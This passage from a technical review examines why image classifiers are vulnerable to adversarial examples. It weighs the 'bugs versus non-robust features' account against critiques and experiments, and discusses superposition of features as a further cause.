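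The researchers estimated the mixture by attacking networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, with 100 steps of targeted PGD. The table gives the share of successful adversarial examples with a score below 0.10, the loosest of the paper's three thresholds for counting an example as a bug. Dashes mark budgets that the paper does not report.

| Dataset and training | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
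|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 64.3% | 39.6% | 14.5% | 0.2% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, sharpness-aware | 27.8% | 16.2% | 3.8% | 0.2% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary on robustified images | – | 40.3% | 30.9% | 9.6% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | – | – | 42.8% | 36.6% | 24.5% | 3.5% |
| SVHN, ordinary | – | 34.7% | 21.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% | – |
| SVHN, sharpness-aware | – | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | – | – |
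| SVHN, ordinary on robustified images | – | 31.9% | 22.9% | 14.0% | 2.2% | – |
| SVHN, adversarial | – | – | 14.2% | 9.4% | 7.0% | 1.3% |

Bugs are common at small perturbation budgets and almost disappear at large ones, but their share also depends on the threshold used to identify them. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 1/255, the share of bugs is 64.3% with a threshold of 0.10 but only 23.1% with a threshold of 0.01. The paper suggests that bugs and feature-based examples lie on a continuum, so no single percentage holds for every threshold.

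Adversarial training shifts the whole pattern towards larger budgets. The CIFAR-10 network trained this way still classified 61.6% of the images correctly at a budget of 8/255, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary network. According to the paper, adversarial training protects against bugs as well as encouraging robust features. The higher percentages in the adversarially trained network's row are compatible with this, because they are shares of far fewer successful attacks.

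### Removing bugs without removing non-robust features

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) offers a way to test whether the two weaknesses are separate. It resembles adversarial training but perturbs the network's parameters instead of the image:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖v‖ ≤ r of L(θ + v, x, y) ]

Here v is a change to the parameters and r limits its length. The method favours parameters where the loss is low and stays low nearby. Earlier research found that SAM makes networks slightly more robust and suggested that it does this by teaching them robust features.

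*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* supports a different explanation. In example plots of the loss around individual images, adversarial bugs lay in narrow dips, while the loss around feature-based examples looked much like the loss around natural images. Training with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) lowered the share of bugs at nearly every perturbation budget. It also raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 66.5% to 79.1% at a budget of 1/255, but at 5/255 robust accuracy was 0.7% with or without SAM.

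The researchers also measured how large a perturbation must be to reverse the features. They computed perturbations from the gradients of the retrained copies and recorded the smallest ones that fooled the attacked network. On CIFAR-10, their average ℓ∞ size was 0.013, or about 3 brightness steps, for both the ordinary and the SAM network, and 0.051, or about 13 steps, for the adversarially trained network. SAM thus appears to remove bugs while leaving the non-robust features as fragile as before, a situation Engstrom and colleagues had described in principle.

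The same measure casts doubt on the robustified dataset, which Ilyas and colleagues built to contain only robust features. In the 2026 replication, a network trained on these images reached 2.0% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. A lack of protection against bugs seems unlikely to explain the low accuracy, because fewer than 10% of the successful attacks on the CIFAR-10 network at that budget counted as bugs. Most attacks also moved the retrained copies, which suggests that the network had learned non-robust features from images that should contain none.

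As a further check, the researchers used this network as the filter for a second robustified dataset. The new images still looked like the random photographs from which the optimisation started, as they do when the filter is an ordinary network. With an adversarially trained filter, the images visibly resemble their labelled class. The paper concludes that robust features contain non-robust ones, so ordinary training on robustified images can still learn non-robust features.

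This conclusion is less certain than the finding that the share of bugs is low. The images were compared by eye, and the copies were apparently trained on the same robustified images as the attacked network. If the optimisation left artificial patterns in those images, all the copies could learn them, and the measure would count them as features even if natural photographs did not contain them. But either explanation contradicts the assumption that the robustified set contains only robust features.

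### How the share depends on the attack

By the 2026 measure, the feature-based account covers nearly all successful adversarial examples for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. It covers about 90% on SVHN at the same budget, and between about a third and three quarters on CIFAR-10 at 1/255, depending on the threshold.

These are shares of the examples that PGD returns, not of all adversarial examples. Every perturbation allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so the larger budget cannot remove any bugs. Nakkiran's attack succeeded on 98.6% of images at 8/255 without transferring, so most images have both a bug and a feature-based example within that budget. PGD mostly finds feature-based examples, probably because training shapes the loss around patterns that recur across the data, and PGD follows the gradient towards them. An attacker who can inspect the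 network can use either kind, but one who can only test perturbations on a substitute network depends on transfer, and so mostly on features that both networks share.

Flaws in the training data can also produce bugs. Label noise did so in Nakkiran's black and white images, and a limited sample did so in the quadratic network on the spheres. Linear separability made no obvious difference, since a flat boundary separates the classes in the first task but cannot in the second. Many networks could also share other sources of vulnerability, such as superposition, in which the directions that encode a network's features overlap. An attack that exploited this overlap might transfer between networks and so count as feature-based under the 2026 measure, even if it did not reverse a pattern that predicts the label.

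## Can robust and non-robust features be separated in real images?

The 2019 experiments relied on training sets meant to separate the two kinds of feature. Ilyas and colleagues set a target for each:

| Training set | Correlation of robust features with the assigned label | Correlation of non-robust features with the assigned label |
|---|---|---|
| Robustified | As in the original data | Zero |
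| Mislabelled, random targets | About zero | Above zero |
| Mislabelled, fixed rule | Below zero | Above zero |

Let F be the set of features that the adversarially trained filter network uses. Formally, in the robustified set, every feature in F should keep its original correlation with the label, and every other feature should have zero correlation with it. Matching the filter's activations enforces the requirement for features in F. Nothing enforces it for the other features, because the experimenter has no access to them. The method assumes that they keep the zero correlation they have in the random starting photograph.

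### How the assumption can fail

The assumption fails if features overlap. Suppose the filter has a single feature, a · x, where a is a unit vector in pixel space and a · x equals the label y. Gradient descent moves the starting image along a until a · x has the right value. Let b be another unit vector whose cosine with a is 0.3. The feature b · x then changes by 0.3 for every unit of change in a · x. It is uncorrelated with the label at the start, but E[y · (b · x)] = 0.3 at the end, even though the optimisation did not include b · x.

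Features that interact can break the assumption even when they depend on separate pixels. Let x₁ equal the label, and let x₂ be 0.05 in three quarters of all images and −0.05 in the rest, whatever the label. The filter uses only x₁, so it does not include the function 20 · x₁ · x₂, which takes the values 1 and −1. The procedure copies x₁ from the target image and leaves x₂ as it was in the starting image, yet this function has a correlation of 0.5 with the label in the resulting training set. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 can lower that to −1.65, mostly by changing x₂. The training set therefore contains a useful non-robust feature, even though the filter's only feature is robust.

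These cases are artificial, and photographs might avoid both problems. But the cases suggest testing for label information in features that the construction was supposed to leave unchanged.

### Robust features in the mislabelled images

With random targets, a new network can also learn from robust features, because an attack pushes them slightly towards the target class. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much a classifier can learn this way. He trained a robust linear classifier on CIFAR-10 and used its ten outputs, one per class, as features. Because these are linear in the pixels, he could calculate their robustness to ℓ2 perturbations of up to 0.25 exactly, without running an attack. He then trained a new linear classifier on the mislabelled images, giving it only these ten numbers per image.

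On the original test set, where guessing would score 10%, the new classifier scored 23.5% after training on random targets and 6.81% after training on the fixed rule. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that total is for Restricted ImageNet, and the CIFAR-10 network scored 63.3%. Robust features can therefore account for at least 13.5 of the 53.3 points by which that network beat guessing. Goh calls this a weak lower bound because a robust deep network might capture robust features that ten linear ones miss. He advises caution about the random-target result and considers the fixed-rule result much safer.

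For two classes, the fixed-rule result also holds for non-linear features. Every image gets the label −y, and a robust feature's correlation with that label is at most −γ after any allowed perturbation, however complicated the feature is.

Let h be the output of a network trained on these images. If the network has learned the new labels, h correlates negatively with y on the perturbed images. If it also classifies ordinary images well, h correlates positively with y on those. An allowed perturbation has then reversed a useful feature's correlation with y, so h is non-robust by definition. The argument doesn't depend on features being independent or data being linearly separable. It is less rigorous with ten classes, because the definitions cover only two. It also shows only that h as a whole is non-robust, and h may well contain robust parts.

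### Learning from a network's mistakes

The mislabelled sets leak information in another way, because a trained network determined which perturbation goes with which label. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) argued that the new network is simply recovering the old one, and that the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues are a roundabout version of distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

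To show that the perturbations are unnecessary, Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, to 63.1% test accuracy. He labelled all 50,000 training images with its predictions and removed the images it had classified correctly. That left 18,768 unaltered photographs, all with wrong labels. A new ResNet-18 trained only on these classified 49.7% of the test images correctly.

He went further with a network that recognised handwritten digits with 99.1% accuracy. He used it to label pictures of clothing from the FashionMNIST dataset, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on these labelled pictures reached 91.04% accuracy on real digits, and 94.5% when he adjusted the pictures to match the digits' brightness statistics.

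Engstrom and colleagues reply that this restates their own hypothesis. The new networks had different architectures from the old one, so they cannot have copied its weights and must have learned its features. If a half-trained network associates green backgrounds with frogs, it will label a horse on grass "frog", and a network trained on that error will learn a cue that helps it recognize real frogs.

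They also reject the idea that a network can be reconstructed from any sufficiently large set of its answers. About d + 1 labelled points can determine a linear classifier in d dimensions, but deep networks are far more flexible. Their main counterexample is Nakkiran's set of non-transferring adversarial examples. A new network trained on this set learned almost nothing about ordinary images, although the attacked network agreed with nearly all the labels. The later repetition with random targets makes this reply stronger than it was in 2019.

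Wallace's clothing experiment still limits what we can conclude from successful learning. The training images contained no digits, so everything the new network learned about digits came from the old network's labels. Its success shows that the old network had learned something that generalises and can be recovered from its labels, but not that the images contain features of the assigned class that someone could isolate.

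A linear classifier makes the connection between the two readings explicit. Starting from zero weights, one gradient step on the simple correlation loss gives, up to a scale factor, the weights w = Σ yₙxₙ, summed over N training images. An attacker who wants image n to receive the label tₙ adds ε · tₙ · w/‖w‖ to it. Training a new classifier on the perturbed images and their new labels gives

w′ = Σ tₙxₙ + εN · w/‖w‖

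With random labels, the terms of the first sum mostly cancel. For 50,000 images of length 25 and a budget of 0.5, the first sum has a length of about 5,600 and the second term 25,000. The new weights therefore point almost exactly along the old ones, so the new classifier generalises about as well as the old one did, whether that was well or badly.

Under the fixed rule with two classes, tₙ = −yₙ, so the first sum is −w and

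w′ = (εN/‖w‖ − 1) · w

The new classifier agrees with the old one if ε is larger than ‖w‖/N, and otherwise predicts the opposite label. The threshold ‖w‖/N is the average of y · (w · x)/‖w‖ over the data. An attacker can lower this average by ε, so learning under the fixed rule succeeds exactly when w · x is a non-robust feature. In this case, the distillation and feature-based explanations describe the same calculation.

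### Theorems about learning from perturbations

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that networks with one hidden layer can also learn from adversarial perturbations. They assume that the training samples are mutually orthogonal (perpendicular as vectors). Under mild further conditions, a network trained on the perturbed samples has the same decision boundary as one trained on ordinary samples, except in specific regions. Even perturbations confined to a few pixels carry enough information about the class for a network to learn from.

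*Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* assumes that the training samples are perpendicular to one another. Such samples are linearly separable whatever their labels, because the weights Σ yₙxₙ/‖xₙ‖² give an output of exactly yₙ on each one. The paper's results therefore cannot cover training samples that need a curved boundary. CIFAR-10 also cannot meet the assumption exactly, because it has 50,000 training images in a space of 3,072 dimensions, which can contain at most 3,072 perpendicular vectors.

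In *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki remove the condition on the data. Their result holds for any distribution, which would include exclusive-or and the concentric spheres. The theorem does not require a flat decision boundary, because a sufficiently wide ReLU network can form curved ones.

Kumano and colleagues' new conditions require a wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units or leaky ReLU units, which let a small fraction of a negative input through. The last layer is frozen, and training follows gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. There are two classes, and the perturbed images receive random labels. Under these conditions, the network trained on mislabelled adversarial examples makes the same predictions as one trained on the correctly labelled originals.

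Deep networks trained on mislabelled CIFAR-10 images fall well short of that agreement. The theorem also gives little support to the idea that robust and non-robust features are separable. If the new network's predictions match those of an ordinary one, the perturbations have conveyed whatever the ordinary network relies on, and the theorem does not limit this to non-robust features.

### Fragile parts of meaningful patterns

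*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, by Jacob Springer, Melanie Mitchell and Garrett Kenyon, tests whether non-robust features are entangled. It calls a non-robust feature entangled if the feature responds to a small piece of a meaningful pattern, such as the texture of a dog's nose, which is fragile by itself but normally occurs with the rest of the dog. A non-robust feature might instead respond to an artefact of the dataset that has nothing to do with the object.

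The experiment combines the two 2019 constructions. The researchers trained classifiers on mislabelled adversarial examples, so that the classifiers should learn only non-robust features. They then rebuilt the test images by matching the activations of an adversarially trained network, so that only robust features should be useful in them. If robust and non-robust features were unrelated, the classifiers should do no better than guessing on the rebuilt images. But those trained under the fixed rule should do worse than guessing, because they have learned to associate robust features with the wrong classes.

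They ran the test on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-9, a reduced version of ImageNet with nine kinds of animal at 64 by 64 pixels. The budgets in the table are the ℓ2 budgets used to train the network that supplied the activations.

| Test images | CIFAR-10, random targets | CIFAR-10, fixed rule | ImageNet-9, random targets | ImageNet-9, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.8% | 21.9% | 49.2% | 38.3% |
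| Rebuilt, ordinary network | 38.8% | 31.8% | 24.8% | 25.4% |
| Rebuilt, budget 1/16 | 23.3% | 11.1% | 24.3% | 23.2% |
| Rebuilt, budget 1/4 | 22.1% | 12.8% | 24.6% | 21.8% |
| Rebuilt, budget 1/2 | 23.4% | 14.3% | 28.6% | 24.4% |
| Rebuilt, budget 1 | 21.4% | 13.2% | 31.4% | 23.7% |

The random-target classifiers score about twice as well as guessing on the rebuilt images, but Goh's leakage could explain some of that. The fixed-rule classifiers, which control for this leakage, reach only 11.1% to 14.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images rebuilt with robust networks, where guessing gives 10%. This small margin probably understates the entanglement, because the robust features in the images bias these classifiers towards wrong answers.

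The paper's 11.1% baseline for guessing makes the ImageNet-9 results look much stronger, but it is right only if the nine classes are equally common. More than half of the categories are dogs in the selection by Ilyas and colleagues that ImageNet-9 follows. On the dataset with balanced classes, the evidence for entanglement is real but modest.

These results also bear on the independence assumption. The rebuilding procedure optimised only the activations of a robust network and started from images unrelated to the label. If classifiers that have learned only non-robust features can still predict the label, something they respond to must have changed along with the robust features. Springer and colleagues attribute this to natural patterns, in which features occur together, as a dog's nose does with the rest of the dog. It could also be a side effect of the optimisation. The 2026 finding that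 robustified images retain non-robust features is consistent with both explanations.

### The same images under other learning methods

The 2019 experiments tested the usefulness of features only by training classifiers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, by Ang Li, Yifei Wang and colleagues, argues that a truly useful feature should help under other learning methods too. A small meaningless mark added to every picture of one class, for example, would predict the label without being a real feature of the object.

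The researchers built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, with the 2019 activation-matching method. On each version they trained networks in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels, and the other three were self-supervised, meaning that the network learns from images alone:

- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs to differently cropped and recoloured copies of the same image.
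- Masked image modelling hides patches of an image and trains the network to fill them in.
- A diffusion model learns to remove noise that the trainer has added.

A linear classifier, trained on the network's outputs for the same constructed images, then classified natural test images. The scores below are its accuracy divided by the accuracy of the same learning method trained on natural images.

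| Learning method | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-10, non-robust | Tiny-ImageNet, robust | Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 0.880 | 0.914 | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Contrastive | 0.791 | 0.433 | 0.775 | 0.074 |
| Masked image modelling | 0.896 | 0.307 | 0.691 | 0.134 |
| Diffusion | 0.831 | 0.512 | 0.861 | 0.141 |

The non-robust images are about as useful as the robust ones for learning with labels on CIFAR-10. Without labels, they lose at least half of their usefulness, and on Tiny-ImageNet they lose nearly all of it. The paper concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

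The experiment's design allows a narrower explanation. Its non-robust CIFAR-10 images are random photographs altered by at most 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm, so their visible content is unrelated to their labels. Self-supervised training does not reward a network for preserving faint patterns when much stronger ones help it match crops or fill in patches. Contrastive learning even trains it to ignore small differences in colour. The final linear classifier then needs the information the network has discarded. In a robust image, the visible content and the label agree, so a network that keeps only visible content does well.

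Under this explanation, the low scores show that a learner needs labels to find non-robust features. The features could still predict the label in natural images, which is all that the 2019 definition requires. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* replaces that definition with a stricter one that judges features by their worst result over all four methods. Its conclusion that the features are "not really useful" holds under this stricter definition.

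### Robustified images under a stronger attack

The same paper re-examines the claim that ordinary training on robustified images produces a robust network, by repeating the construction and testing the resulting classifier with 1,000 steps of PGD and with AutoAttack. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, accuracy was 15.7% under PGD and 3.7% under AutoAttack. When the filter was a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks and the test used an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, accuracy was 17.6% under PGD and 3.5% under AutoAttack.

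Running PGD for more steps had made little difference in the 2019 tests, so the kind of attack seems to matter more than the number of steps. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* proposes as an explanation that images made by gradient descent on the pixels may teach a network to have uninformative gradients. An attack that follows those gradients then fails even though adversarial examples exist nearby.

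Networks trained on the robustified images with the three self-supervised methods did no better. They kept between 0.2% and 2.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, about the same as networks trained on natural images. According to the paper, Nikolaos Tsilivis, Jingtong Su and Julia Kempe had already found in 2022 that supervised training on the robustified set of Ilyas and colleagues does not produce robust networks.

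Most of the apparent robustness disappears under a better attack, which considerably weakens one of the two main experiments behind the feature-based account. The mislabelled-dataset experiments are unaffected because they measure accuracy on unmodified images, without any attack during testing.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* also questions whether real datasets contain any robust features, or at least whether anyone can extract them. The doubt about extraction is justified, but it goes too far to doubt that robust features exist. When an adversarially trained network separates two classes well under attack, the function it computes stays correlated with the label, which makes that function a robust feature by definition.

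### Features taken from a kernel

Tsilivis and Kempe defined features through the neural tangent kernel instead of constructing images. This kernel measures how similar two inputs are for training, in that it indicates how much a small training step on one would change the network's output on the other. It is the inner product of the gradients of the output with respect to the network's parameters at the two inputs. Very wide networks trained in small steps behave approximately like regression with this kernel.

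Let K be the table of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, with eigenvectors vᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ, and let k(x) list the kernel values between a new input x and each training input. With y as the list of training labels, the prediction is

f(x) = Σ (vᵢ · y / λᵢ) · (vᵢ · k(x))

Each vᵢ · k(x) is a feature in the 2019 sense. It can be highly non-linear in the pixels, but the prediction is exactly a weighted sum of these features. The readout is therefore linear, as in the formal model, without assuming that a flat boundary in pixel space separates the classes. Tsilivis and Kempe could then examine each feature's usefulness and robustness. They found that the robust features tend to have the largest eigenvalues, so training learns them early.

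The kernel defines a specific list of features. Over the training inputs, the values of any two features form orthogonal vectors, so the features are separate in a statistical sense. But changing the pixels of x changes the entries of k(x), and every feature depends on all of those entries, so an attacker who targets one feature will generally change the others too. The list is also specific to an architecture and training set, and it describes a network only as long as the network's kernel stays roughly constant during training.

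### Data, training and extraction

Once the allowed perturbations are fixed, the data determine whether any single function of an image is robust or non-robust. The fixed-rule experiment is good evidence that some functions of natural images are useful but non-robust.

Which of these functions a network uses depends on how it learns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* also tested transfer between learning methods. Adversarial examples transferred well among three architectures trained with labels, but poorly between a network trained with labels and one with the same architecture trained by contrastive learning. Attacking the contrastive loss had only a limited effect on the classification loss, and vice versa. If transfer comes from shared features, two networks evidently need the same training objective as well as the same data to rely on many of the same ones.

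Ordinary networks may share fewer fragile features than the account suggests, even with the same objective. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, an ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 58.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images rebuilt from another ordinary network's activations, but 79.9% of those rebuilt from a network with slight adversarial training (at a budget of 1/16). The comparison is not entirely fair, because images rebuilt from an ordinary network stay closer to the random photograph they started from, and its visible content can mislead the classifier. Testing whether attacks aimed at a chosen wrong class transfer between networks avoids that problem. These attacks rarely transferred from an ordinary network but did so much more often from a slightly robust one.

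How whole images are sorted into robust and non-robust versions depends mostly on the extraction method. Activation matching preserves what one filter network responds to, and evidence from stronger attacks and from entanglement indicates that this includes fragile features. A linear readout does not prevent this, since the features it adds up can still share pixels or interact. The feature-based account can explain why fragile patterns help a classifier without assuming a clean separation. However, its prediction that removing those patterns from the training images will make the classifier robust does depend on one, and that prediction has held up poorly.

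## Are features directions inside a network, and do attacks exploit their overlap?

Robust and non-robust features are hard to separate in images. One possible reason is that the same activations inside the network represent many features at once. If so, an attacker who changes some of these features would also disturb others.

This idea depends on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that a network encodes each meaningful property of its input, such as being written in French, as a direction in activation space. In the form used by Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, an input x produces activations h of approximately

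h(x) ≈ a₁(x) · v₁ + a₂(x) · v₂ + … + a_M(x) · v_M

Each vector v is the direction of one property, or feature, and the number a(x) measures how strongly that property is present. If two inputs differ mainly in one property, their activations should differ by a multiple of that property's direction.

A layer with d activations can have at most d perpendicular directions, and networks often need more. ResNet-18 computes scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 activations. Llama 3 8B, a language model, computes scores for more than 128,000 possible next words and word fragments from 4,096 activations. In superposition, a network encodes more features than a layer has activations by using directions that are not all perpendicular. The network can still recover each feature approximately because most features are absent from any given input.

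### How small overlaps add up

Suppose a network reads feature j by projecting the activations onto v_j, and every direction has length 1. Inserting the sum for h gives

v_j · h = a_j + Σ a_i · (v_j · v_i), with the sum running over every i other than j

The first term is the correct value. The second is interference from the other features, each weighted by the overlap between its direction and v_j.

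In a space of 512 dimensions, 1,000 other features might each have an overlap of 0.03 or −0.03 with v_j, which is about as small as the overlaps can be for so many directions. If an ordinary input contains ten of these features at strength 1, their contributions partly cancel, and the interference is typically about 0.09. An attacker can change all 1,000 features by 0.05 each, raising those with a positive overlap and lowering the rest. The readout then shifts by 1,000 · 0.05 · 0.03 = 1.5, which is more than feature j's value of 1 when fully present. Goodfellow and colleagues make the same argument about many tiny pixel changes, with weights in place of overlaps.

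Gorton and Lewis (2025) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that networks can suppress ordinary interference with a negative bias. A ReLU unit with a bias of −0.3 outputs zero for an interference of 0.09 but 1.2 for the attacker's 1.5. Such false activations then enter the next layer, where the attacker can exploit further overlaps.

### Changing the amount of overlap

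Gorton and Lewis tested this in a toy model that Elhage and colleagues had introduced in 2022. The network compresses an input of 100 features into 20 activations and then tries to reconstruct it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. The column's length is about 1 if the network has learned the feature and about 0 if the network has dropped it, so the sum of the squared entries of W, divided by 20, gives the number of learned features per dimension.

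A network can store more features when each one is rarely present in the inputs, because rare features seldom interfere with each other. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 models on data in which each feature was present in 10% to 100% of the inputs. They then attacked each model with an ℓ2 budget of 10% of the average input length. Models with more superposition were more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped where the feature directions formed opposite pairs. In each pair, the presence of one feature pushes the readout of the other below zero, and the ReLU sets it to zero.

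Making features rarer also changes the data, so this comparison alone does not isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that this change in the data should, if anything, make the models look more robust. They also trained models adversarially on the same data, and these models stored fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable. In one pair, the ordinary model had about twice the average overlap of the robust one. But the adversarially trained models were often more robust than expected from their amount of superposition, so the arrangement of the directions probably matters too.

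*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, by an independent researcher, tries to explain this effect with the same toy model. In one experiment, 30 features had an amplitude of 6 and the other 70 had an amplitude of 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every level of sparsity tested, while ordinary training dropped none of them at the two highest levels. The paper concludes that adversarial training drops non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to fit into the same space.

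The design makes this result almost inevitable, because the attack budget works out to about 1, five times the largest value a weak feature can take. The paper's conclusion is harder to reconcile with another of its experiments, in which all 100 features had the same distribution. The data therefore made no feature more fragile than the rest, yet adversarial training still dropped more features than ordinary training did. In a small enough space, adversarial training may discard features simply because there is no room to encode them safely.

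Both papers study networks that copy their input. An attack on such a network causes a large reconstruction error, not a wrong label.

### Predicting an attack from the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues used a task with labels. Each input contains some amount of evidence for each of k classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. A linear network compresses the input into m activations, where m is smaller than k, and computes a score for each class:

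h = W_e x, z = W_d h

Because the labelling rule is known, Stevinson and colleagues could check that the correct label stayed the same after each attack.

Three classes in two dimensions are enough to show how an attack works. Let the directions be v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1) and v₃ = (1, −1)/√2, and let the network use the same directions to compute the scores.

| Evidence for classes 1, 2 and 3 | Correct label | Scores for classes 1, 2 and 3 | Predicted label |
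|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.9, 0.1 | 2 | 0.57, 0.83, −0.18 | 2 |
| 0.5, 0.9, 0.3 | 2 | 0.71, 0.69, 0.02 | 1 |

The attacker adds a little evidence for class 3, and the network's prediction switches from class 2 to class 1. If the three directions were perpendicular, each score would equal the evidence for its class, and the same attack would not change the prediction.

Stevinson and colleagues prove that the best ℓ2 perturbation for raising the score of class t above that of class s is

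δ ∝ W_eᵀ (w_t − w_s)

where w_t and w_s are the vectors that the network uses to read off the two scores. The perturbation changes the gap between the scores by (w_t − w_s) · W_e δ. This is the dot product of δ with W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s), so it is largest when the two point the same way. In the example, the best attack from class 2 to class 1 changes the evidence for the three classes in the proportions 1 : −1 : 1.41. The class that is neither source nor target changes most. If v₃ were (1, 1)/√2 instead, its share would be zero, although the network would still have three classes in two dimensions. The number of dimensions therefore does not determine the attack without the arrangement of the directions.

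The perturbations PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the direction given by this formula for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions scored about zero. The agreement is not very surprising, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the score gap, which a gradient attack will follow whatever produced the weights. It is more informative that the similarity was still 0.92 for 90 classes when the network had a ReLU on its output, and that it was 0.55 for Square Attack, which does not use gradients.

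The better evidence for superposition as a cause comes from varying the number of classes and dimensions. When the two were equal, the networks learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts at each tested budget produced no adversarial examples. Robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.2 fell as the number of classes per dimension rose:

| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
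| Network with 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Network with 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Adding classes also makes the task harder, since the second-highest class score tends to be closer to the highest. But one extra class is unlikely to explain the drop from 92.0% with five classes in five dimensions to 31.0% with six classes in two dimensions.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, also objects that widening a network adds capacity, which differs from removing overlap at a fixed width. According to the survey, it is an open question whether anyone can remove overlap this way in practice and gain robustness without losing task performance.

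### Transfer through shared geometry

Superposition could also explain why attacks made for one network can fool another. If the feature directions in two networks differ only by a rotation, their dot products are the same, so both networks have the same best attack. Stevinson and colleagues proposed that the data determine how similarly two networks arrange their features, because a network benefits when features that often occur together don't interfere with each other.

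They trained networks from different random starting weights on three kinds of data. When the evidence for each class occurred independently, each network arranged its directions differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When classes occurred in pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a cycle in which neighbours tended to occur together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

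The attacks that did not transfer are adversarial bugs, since they exploit the accidental arrangement of one network. The attacks on the cyclic data exploit an overlap that many networks share, but they may also involve predictive patterns, because evidence for a neighbouring class helps predict the label in these data.

### Overlap in image classifiers

To test the theory on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, with a bottleneck of m activations before the last layer. They asked whether the overlaps in the last layer predict an attack's side effects on the scores of other classes. For example, an attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". They compared the attack's estimated effect on the score of each class c, other than the source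 s and the target t, with the overlap w_c · (w_t − w_s).

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, with attacks at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. The average overlap is the mean absolute cosine between the vectors of different classes.

| Width of the bottleneck | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between predicted and actual side effects | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Average overlap | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
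| Accuracy on unmodified images | 57.6% | 78.2% | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| Accuracy under attack | 11.5% | 12.9% | 13.4% | 13.8% |

The high correlation in narrow bottlenecks is partly due to geometry. With ten classes in two dimensions, any push from one class towards another must also change most of the other classes' scores, by amounts that depend on the overlaps.

The last row is more relevant to the cause of adversarial examples. Widening the bottleneck removed most of the overlap in the last layer but left the network almost as vulnerable as before. Of the images the network classified correctly before the attack, the share it still classified correctly afterward fell from 20% to 15%. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that the vulnerability does not come from reduced capacity, because accuracy on blurred and noisy images improved with width, from 50.2% to 77.2%. But the same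 figures suggest that overlap in the last layer is not the main cause, though overlap in earlier layers could still contribute.

Overlap can also arise without an explicit bottleneck. Weight decay, a common training method that penalises large weights, can reduce the number of dimensions a network effectively uses. In a transformer without a bottleneck, stronger weight decay lowered this number from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

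Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. An attack uses whichever weakness it can exploit with the smallest perturbation, and they expect superposition to matter most in networks with little spare capacity.

### Does adversarial training reduce superposition in real networks?

Researchers can't read a large network's feature directions directly from its inner layers, so they estimate superposition with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder approximates a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a much larger learned dictionary. Gorton and Lewis trained such autoencoders on ImageNet ResNet18 networks that other researchers had made robust to ℓ2 attacks of different sizes. With the same number of directions allowed per input, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks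 more accurately.

Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, since a network with fewer overlapping features should be easier to reconstruct. They could think of no other explanation, but the activations of robust networks may instead vary along fewer dimensions, which would make them easier to reconstruct even if the features overlapped as much within those dimensions.

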